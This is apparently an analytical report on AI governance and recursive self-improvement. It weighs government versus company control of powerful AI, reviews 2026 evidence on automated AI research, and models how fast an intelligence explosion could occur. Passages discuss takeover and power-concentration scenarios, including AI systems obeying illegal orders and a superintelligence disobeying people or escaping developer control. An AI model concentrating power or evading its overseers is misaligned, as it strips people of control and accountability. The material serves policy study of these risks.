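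The usual reply to "stop if you can't control it" is that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful one. Sacks applies the same reasoning to countries when he says the United States cannot pause because China would continue. He could answer that one government can bind all American companies, while no higher authority can bind both countries. But that would imply the American government could stop the companies from racing each other, which is what Amodei wants it to do.

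Sacks is right that companies can act on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026 without a law requiring it, though Anthropic's delay lasted only weeks. Like the companies, Sacks has a financial interest in the dispute, because he has invested in several large technology firms, including SpaceX, which develops AI models.

### Who would hold the power

The most serious argument against government control is that a state with a self-improving AI system might escape every check on its power. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. English kings needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and Parliament used this to take power from them. A president who wanted to ignore the courts or cancel an election would need help from soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and enough of them might refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, they might carry out any order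 unless their developers had built them to refuse illegal ones. A government that owned the most profitable companies might also depend less on taxpayers.

Self-improvement would make such abuse harder to correct. Courts and legislatures usually respond to an abuse after it has happened, which works only if they are still strong enough to undo it. A government whose systems improved greatly within months could use them to monitor opponents, find legal loopholes and influence voters while judges and legislators had much weaker tools. Whoever controlled the first system could decide whose orders its successors would follow. Secrecy rules might keep most members of Congress from learning about any of this.

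Sacks fears a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free speech organisation, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

A company in sole control of such a system could do much the same. In an interview broadcast on 24 September 2026, Kokotajlo said that whoever controlled an "army of superintelligences" could control the country. Even if a company kept its systems obedient, he said, a tiny group would hold the greatest concentration of power in history. Burg and Jekielek of The Epoch Times report that he does not see nationalization as the solution, because it would shift the power to the presidency, "and then you have to worry about that too".

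A government could misuse a powerful AI system at once, because it already has an army, prisons and the authority to make laws. A company would first have to gain comparable power, perhaps by making officials dependent on it or by hacking their systems. But citizens can vote a government out, which they can't do to a company's chief executive. A partnership between a government and a company could combine the two dangers, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where officials and executives together acquire power over everyone else.

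Sacks's statements are hard to reconcile. In September he called public fear of superintelligence "a panic", but in November he warned that a federal licensing agency would lead to a surveillance and censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence". If the technology could make a government that powerful, it could presumably do the same for a company. He does worry about one danger from the companies, that they will train a superintelligence to believe it has moral status and is free to disobey people. But he worries there about a company losing control of the technology, and doesn't address what a company could do if it kept control.

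Opponents of government control disagree about what the problem is. Trump dismisses the worst predictions, Sacks thinks the risks are manageable, and Thierer treats AI much like earlier communications technologies. Proof that AI systems were escaping their developers' control would weaken their case considerably. Kokotajlo already accepts that danger but still distrusts a presidency with sole control of superintelligence. More evidence of AI's power would not reassure him about government control, because more powerful AI would make any owner more dangerous.

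People who think the danger is small may object to government ownership, but a government can prepare for the danger without owning anything. Inspecting a system also gives officials much less power than operating it, which should ease the concerns of people who fear the state more than the companies. Sacks is right that even inspectors could abuse their position by refusing to approve a model until it gave the answers they liked. A law could reduce that risk by naming the dangers that justify blocking a model and letting companies appeal. The senators' plan would allow a challenge in federal court.

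Thierer prefers to rely on competition among many AI companies, so that no official or executive controls what everyone reads. That would work well as long as the companies had similar capabilities. But if automated research let the leader improve faster than everyone else, competition might disappear without any government interference, and the public would depend on one company's restraint.

Kokotajlo wants the government to make the five largest American developers slow down and move resources from autonomous AI development to serving customers and medical research. That would give the state less power than nationalization, because officials would not control the AI systems themselves. The government would still need enough power to make some of the richest companies in the world obey.

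## How much AI research AI does now, and whether research has sped up

Kokotajlo and Amodei both want to restrain the automation of AI research, and AI systems already do much of that work. The case for acting soon is stronger if this has already sped up AI progress. The leading companies published a great deal about the automation of AI research in 2026, but most of their figures measure how much of the work AI systems do, which is easier to measure than how much research has sped up.

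### The share of the work

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may understate Claude's share, because Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

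In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. In March 2026 it asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

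Surveys like this are weak evidence. In May, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on an earlier survey of its staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

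Unlike a count of code, Anthropic's index of automated research gives some indication of who decided what to build, because it uses Epoch AI's scale to rate how independently Claude works. At level AL4, Anthropic describes Claude as leading the work while a person only supervises. The share of research at that level rose from 1% in March to 26% by August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's independence, the 26% is too high, but the steep rise could still be real if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

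According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but an hour of agent time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's time, particularly when one person runs four or more agents at once and cannot check them all closely.

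OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more experiments. Researchers asked their human colleagues for help less often, and one team stopped holding its sessions for fixing other people's experiments. High-level planning was still a very small share of the agents' output. This share may understate their influence on planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision about what to study takes far fewer tokens than the code needed to study it.

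In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so OpenAI's researchers usually could not leave the system to do half a day's work on its own. They also still decided what to study and which results to pursue.

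Google's description is less precise. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, the company says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". That could cover anything from asking an AI system for one suggestion a day to leaving it to run a whole project.

### How well AI systems do research

AI systems do best at research tasks with a fixed goal and a quick way to check the result. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise of making code that trains a small language model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude can change the code, time it and try again any number of times. Clark reports average speeds of 2.9 times the original for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November, and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need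 four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

The speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that companies use for their largest training runs, so the result does not mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The exercise is more useful for comparing models with one another and with people.

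Anthropic has also given Claude an open research problem, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between how well the strong model performed when the weak one taught it and how well it performed when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which devised every experiment themselves, closed 97% using about $18,000 of computing.

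The comparison favours the agents, because they worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, a company can buy 800 hours of agent time much more easily than it can hire 20 good researchers for a week. If a problem has a clear score, the extra hours may matter more than the quality of each hour's work.

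In a harder test, agents try to improve small AI models that have finished their main training, which is close to what developers do with their own products. According to Clark, the best agents scored between 25% and 28% in April 2026. The versions human developers had produced scored 51%.

It is less clear whether AI systems are getting better at research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in its own records when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared Claude's proposed step with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step as better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

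Those were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Assuming all research decisions resemble one group or the other, Mythos Preview would choose better overall only if the researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time. Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that, so the test suggests that Claude could be useful for second opinions but was not ready to replace them.

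A newer test, Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, gives less reason to think judgement is improving. It measures how well models judge AI safety research. Mowshowitz reports that when testers remove a shortcut to the answers, scores decline from one model to the next, and OpenAI's models do worse than chance. He suggests the models may have a different philosophy of research from the people who wrote the answers. That would make the test a poor measure of judgement, but it also shows how hard judgement is to measure.

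Narayanan's group avoided this problem in its test of AI agents by having experts judge the finished papers. The experts rejected them. The test was small, but it measured whether people working on the same problem would accept the result as research, which automatic scoring does not.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of what AI systems can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task in a set, mostly software tasks, would take skilled people. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system's predicted chance of success is 50%.

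This horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic says the horizon used to double about every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year, and now doubles about every four months, which is about eightfold growth a year.

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but could not measure it precisely because that is near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs to see it fail at enough tasks, and few of its tasks are long enough for the best models. A small change in the results of those few tasks could therefore move the estimate by many hours. Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive to create because METR has to find out how long each one takes a person.

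Some forecasters have extrapolated beyond the tasks that have been tested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based it on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, so it assumes that the past relationship between that index and the time horizon still holds for untested tasks.

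A 50% chance of success is also much lower than most employers would accept from a person working alone. Naam says Mythos Preview's horizon is four hours at an 80% success rate. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, the simplest curve of the usual kind that fits both figures gives a 16 ÷ (16 + *t*) chance of success on a task *t* hours long.

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success on this curve |
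|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

The curve is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can sometimes complete two days of work and still need supervision. A company that wanted 99% reliability could let the model work unsupervised only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

Naam argues that even these figures greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI systems. At Google, the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, they had the same success rate on 16-minute tasks, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tests predicted task lengths of roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

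Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who knew the code might be up to ten times as fast. Even if the whole tenfold difference applied, the extrapolations would still be three or four times too high. Naam attributes the rest of the gap to the messiness of real work. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes many of the vague requests people make of one another.

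He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This is his most important claim, because a fixed gap between benchmark and real-world performance would matter little. A system 33 times worse than its benchmark results suggested would reach that level in about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But if the gap keeps growing, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI systems will be able to do research alone.

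The company data are also biased, because researchers give AI systems harder tasks as the systems improve. Two tasks that would each take an hour can differ greatly in difficulty. If staff used to delegate routine coding and now delegate puzzles they have failed to solve themselves, success rates could stay flat while the systems improved considerably. METR's tasks avoid this bias because they stay the same from one model to the next. Neither measure is enough to show how quickly AI systems are becoming able to replace researchers, but Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of independent research.

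### Whether Anthropic is moving twice as fast

A company could automate much of its research without making faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress directly when it examined Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The German version of METR's report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

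METR is less certain about the pace of progress than that interval suggests. Most of its staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times. The index gives more weight to tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on vaguer tasks may have been slower. METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months.

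It is harder to work out how much of this acceleration AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute was not the cause. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to increased use of AI in research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Naam writes that Anthropic expects to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. On these central estimates, Anthropic had not quite reached that threshold by October.

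Research led by Claude cannot explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, because Claude was still leading only 1% of the company's research in March 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part at that stage, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had helped mainly by assisting people. Claude was already writing a lot of code by then, so assistance could account for some of the early acceleration.

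In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes reinforcement learning as a different cause. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. The blogger points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained this way. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that acceleration. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

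This would also explain why the industry has not accelerated a second time. In 2024, the score of the best available model on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast as before, and it has risen at a roughly constant rate since. OpenAI set that pace at first, and then Anthropic caught up. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, according to Mowshowitz. If automated research had doubled the pace at every leading company, the best score should have started to rise faster again.

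METR acknowledges a related weakness in its estimate, that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. A company that starts from a low rate can double it by doing only what its competitors have already done. Naam agrees that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on experiments and staff.

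If Anthropic's progress sped up because of a one-off benefit from a better training method, it should continue at about the new rate or slow down as the benefit runs out. If automation is the main cause, progress should accelerate further now that Claude leads a quarter of the research. METR found signs of a recent increase, which slightly favour automation, but outsiders can't tell how strong those signs are because of Anthropic's redactions. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

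### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Later stages teach a model to reason, follow instructions and behave well, but they build on what it learned in pretraining.

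The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss. Testers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

OpenAI tests how well its models predict its own code, token by token. A perfect prediction would score zero, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that OpenAI used for mathematics in 2026 about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

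Pachocki associates those seemingly small gains with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason step by step, and the 2026 model began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects more such changes when scores reach about 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, plotted by release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

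This is a much greater change than the twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but it does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. The steep line covers only a few months. OpenAI's progress on this measure has come in jumps, and a line that starts at the beginning of a jump will be steep. For example, OpenAI's score fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released within about a year of each other. At the average rate that Cotra and colleagues found for 2022 to early 2026, the same fall would have taken more than three and a half years.

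In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, though he says AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of the ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI could apply all the improvements from that research at once and use the larger supply of chips it had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it should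 be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

This explanation fits Pachocki's footnote and the timing of the change. If it is right, progress should slow again once OpenAI has used up the accumulated research and chips. If log-perplexity keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the explanation will look much less plausible, unless OpenAI also keeps increasing its compute very quickly.

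Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss is an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist proposes as the cause of the acceleration at both companies. The curves also don't show which company is ahead, because developers test their models on different text, and OpenAI's code may be easier or harder to predict than whatever Anthropic uses.

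### How the share can rise faster than the pace

An Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, and the median researcher reports four times the output, but METR estimates that progress is only about twice as fast. These figures are compatible because much of the work AI systems do adds to people's work without replacing it.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, reducing one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says nobody would have done this work without Claude, so it did not save the company four years. The fixes increased Claude's share of the work at Anthropic, but they may have done little to speed up development of the next model.

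AI can do most of a team's research tasks without speeding up its research much. Suppose a team completes 100 useful tasks a month. AI systems then start doing another 300 a month that the team wouldn't otherwise have attempted, each worth a twentieth as much as one of the original tasks. AI now does 75% of the tasks, but the team produces only 15% more value.

Even if AI does useful work, research may not speed up in proportion. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown significantly. Without the added chips, they might have had to run smaller experiments or wait for one another. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures on agents, as Amdahl's law would predict.

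Progress can also accelerate while AI's share of the work stays the same, if a company buys more chips or benefits from an old idea. A useful measurement would therefore separate better methods from more compute. One could choose a fixed level of performance, such as a log-perplexity of 0.8, and record how much compute a company needs to reach it each month. If that amount fell faster and faster, the company's methods would be improving more quickly, no matter how many chips it had bought. OpenAI's published curve cannot show this because it plots performance against release dates. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who says that more efficient use of compute appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

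A company could not tell from efficiency figures alone whether people or AI systems had found the better methods. To find out, it would need to compare research done with and without AI assistance. It could randomly assign similar projects to teams with different levels of AI access, then have people judge the results without knowing which team produced them. This would hold back some of the company's researchers by denying them their best tools, and a short trial might miss improvements whose benefits take months to appear.

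Anthropic's 14-day wait already makes an easier comparison possible. Capabilities researchers have to use the previous model during those two weeks and can then switch to the new one. If Anthropic recorded how quickly they completed comparable experiments before and after the switch, it could estimate how much each new generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Two weeks is short, and researchers might postpone their most ambitious experiments until the new model was available, which would exaggerate its benefits. But the speedup from each new model matters more to an intelligence explosion than the total share of work AI does, because the feedback loop can accelerate only if each new model is better at research than the last.

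## How much progress a year of fully automated research could hold

Nobody can yet measure the progress from a year of fully automated research, because no company has automated all of its research. Economists and forecasters estimate it with a model of how research effort turns into progress. The model is short enough to work through by hand, and the estimate for a single year depends much more on some inputs than on others.

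### The growth model

The model follows one quantity, software efficiency, or *A*. When *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to get the same result. The growth rate of *A*, written *g*, depends on the amount of research labour, *L*, and on how many of the easy improvements researchers have already found. The economist Charles Jones published the standard formula in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

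*g* = *c* × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the pace halves every time efficiency doubles, unless the workforce grows.

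While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties *L* to *A*, because the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips grows in proportion to efficiency. Replacing *L* with *A* gives:

*g* = *g*₀ × *A*^(λ − β)

In this version, *g*₀ is the growth rate on the day of full automation, and *A* starts at 1. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ ÷ β. Each improvement speeds up the next when *r* is above 1, so progress accelerates, and slows the next when *r* is below 1, so progress fades.

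How soon the acceleration comes depends on the difference between the exponents, λ − β, which can be called *k*. Because *g* is proportional to *A*^*k*, it grows at the rate *k* × *g*, and a little calculus shows that 1/*g* falls by *k* every year. The pace reaches ten times its starting value when 1/*g* has fallen by nine tenths. Therefore:

years to a tenfold pace = 0.9 ÷ (*k* × *g*₀)

efficiency after *t* years = (1 − *k* × *g*₀ × *t*)^(−1/*k*)

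Both results assume that the developer's stock of chips stays the same and nothing else gets in the way.

### The first year in numbers

The calculation requires a starting rate of progress, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates. A 2024 study found that pretraining efficiency tripled each year. Later estimates for the whole process of building a model are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The range is wide partly because outsiders know little about how much compute went into models released since 2024.

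If λ is 1 and *r* is 1.5, then β is two thirds and *k* is one third. If efficiency initially triples every year, *g*₀ is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Progress then takes 0.9 ÷ (0.333 × 1.10), or about 2.5 years, to reach ten times its initial pace.

| Growth in efficiency at the start | Gain in the first year | Pace after one year, compared with the start | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
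| 3-fold a year | 3.9-fold | 1.6 times | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold a year | 15-fold | 2.5 times | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold a year | 80-fold | 4.3 times | 1.2 years |

The feedback adds little in the first year at the lowest starting rate, since efficiency would have tripled anyway, but at the highest rate it increases the gain from tenfold to 80-fold.

The figures above leave out the sudden jump in labour on the day of full automation, from thousands of staff to perhaps the equivalent of millions. That jump would raise the pace of progress before any feedback began. If it doubled the pace, the first-year gain in the threefold case would be 52-fold instead of 3.9-fold. If it made the pace 2.67 times as fast, the gain would be roughly 100,000-fold, the decade of progress in a year that Aschenbrenner predicted. At 2.74 times, the formula gives infinite efficiency before the year is over, so it no longer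 describes anything real.

The value of *r* matters little over the same period. In the threefold case without a jump, the first-year gain is 3.4-fold if *r* is 1.2 and 4.7-fold if *r* is 1.9. Even if *r* is only 0.7, so that progress slows from the first day, efficiency still grows 2.5-fold. A larger initial speedup can produce a large gain even when *r* is low. If *r* were 0.7 but automation immediately made research ten times as fast, efficiency would grow 58-fold in twelve months. That is almost four years of progress at the old rate, although the pace would have fallen to less than twice the old one by the end of the year.

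### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Whether the acceleration lasts beyond the first year does depend on *r*, which researchers can estimate from history. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The formula then implies that *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. If a field's workforce doubled every year while its efficiency quadrupled, *r* would be 2.

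Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the language model interval lies wholly above 1. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. They warn that the data are shakier than most people in the debate realise.

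Chan and colleagues average the results for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, or slightly more than sixfold growth a year, so the next two doublings take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace is more than ten times its starting value. The continuous formula gives 15 months, mainly because Chan and colleagues count a full 4.5 months for the first doubling even though the pace would already be rising.

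A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which leaves no room for researchers getting in one another's way. With the same *r*, Chan and colleagues' method would give about 23 months to reach a tenfold pace if λ were 1, and more than three and a half years if it were 0.5. Their figure of a year and a half is therefore towards the fast end of what their estimate of *r* allows, before any jump in labour.

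Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of *r* could be wrong. The historical data come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, so some gains attributed to software may have come from chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves efficiency greatly in large training runs but only a little in small ones, so *r* would probably have been lower without growing compute. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also treat a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to some larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

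The existing estimates measure how efficiently AI models can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mainly uses estimates of running efficiency. It combines four estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and compares this with OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an *r* of about 1.08. The paper's preferred single estimate, based on the falling cost of answering graduate-level science questions, would give about 1.4.

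Older work on software in general suggests the same. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, uses a figure of about 1.25 from a study that covered fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the same study and concludes that returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Most central estimates are above 1, but not by enough to safely assume acceleration once other obstacles are taken into account.

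### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration

A larger workforce would still have to share the same chips, though it could get more out of them by choosing and designing experiments better. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each value of σ would mean in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that *r* still decides the outcome. If it is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually stops the acceleration however large the workforce becomes, unless ideas get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. If σ is 1, compute and labour each account for a fixed share of research effort. With a 40% share for compute, an *r* of 1.5 would effectively be 0.9,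 and progress would fade.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, as a company would if it could easily substitute compute for researchers. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

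They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. A method that worked in a small model may fail in a large one, so a company may need tests close to the size of its best models. Those models grew so quickly that one such test became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as if they could not replace the tests with staff. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

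Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations. The second has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so they in effect assumed that this number never changed. They admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The press figure may also have been wrong, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%.

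Even if σ is below 1, software progress could accelerate greatly before reaching a limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives an example where σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The limit falls quickly as σ gets smaller. If σ is 0.5 and compute and labour start with equal weight, unlimited labour could only double the pace. Compute per researcher has already changed by orders of magnitude without compute or labour becoming a hard limit, which is evidence against a very low σ. That evidence is weaker if only near-frontier experiments count.

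Some improvements may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues report a finding that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If all improvements depended on scale in this way, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon find methods that their company lacked the compute to use. But companies may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. Automated researchers with limited chips could look for methods that improve small models instead.

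### Work that people or machines cannot speed up

Economists have tested the growth formula mostly on industries that improve by a few percent a year, so it may not hold for a workforce that grows a thousandfold. The economist Philip Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after research is fully automated. If an advance takes ten experiments that each last a week, and each depends on the result of the one before, a million researchers will still need ten weeks. In the formula, λ would then fall towards zero as the workforce grows. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast if λ were 0.5, but only four times as fast if it were 0.2.

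Cunningham and colleagues describe a small test by METR in which agents already show a similar pattern. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run with present systems, but it is a reason to doubt that ten times as much agent time will produce anything close to ten times the progress.

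Hard-to-automate tasks are a different kind of limit. They matter more before full automation, since none should remain after it. According to Chan and colleagues, a mathematical study by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite these tasks.

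Their method accounts for how progress in one field helps the other. Suppose a 10% improvement in software increased monthly software progress by 7% and hardware progress by 4%, and a 10% improvement in hardware increased hardware progress by 7% and software progress by 4%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 7 is less than 10, but together they could, because 7 and 4 make 11. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is above 1, and here it would be 1.1. Because this feedback depends on new chips, which take years to reach a data centre, it makes an explosion more plausible over a decade than over a year.

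Automated research could also accelerate only for a while, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI systems mainly sped up one part of the work, such as optimising the code that runs on chips. If the code already achieves half of what the chips allow, perfecting it can only double its efficiency. After that, progress would depend on the work that AI systems did less well.

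### The time between generations

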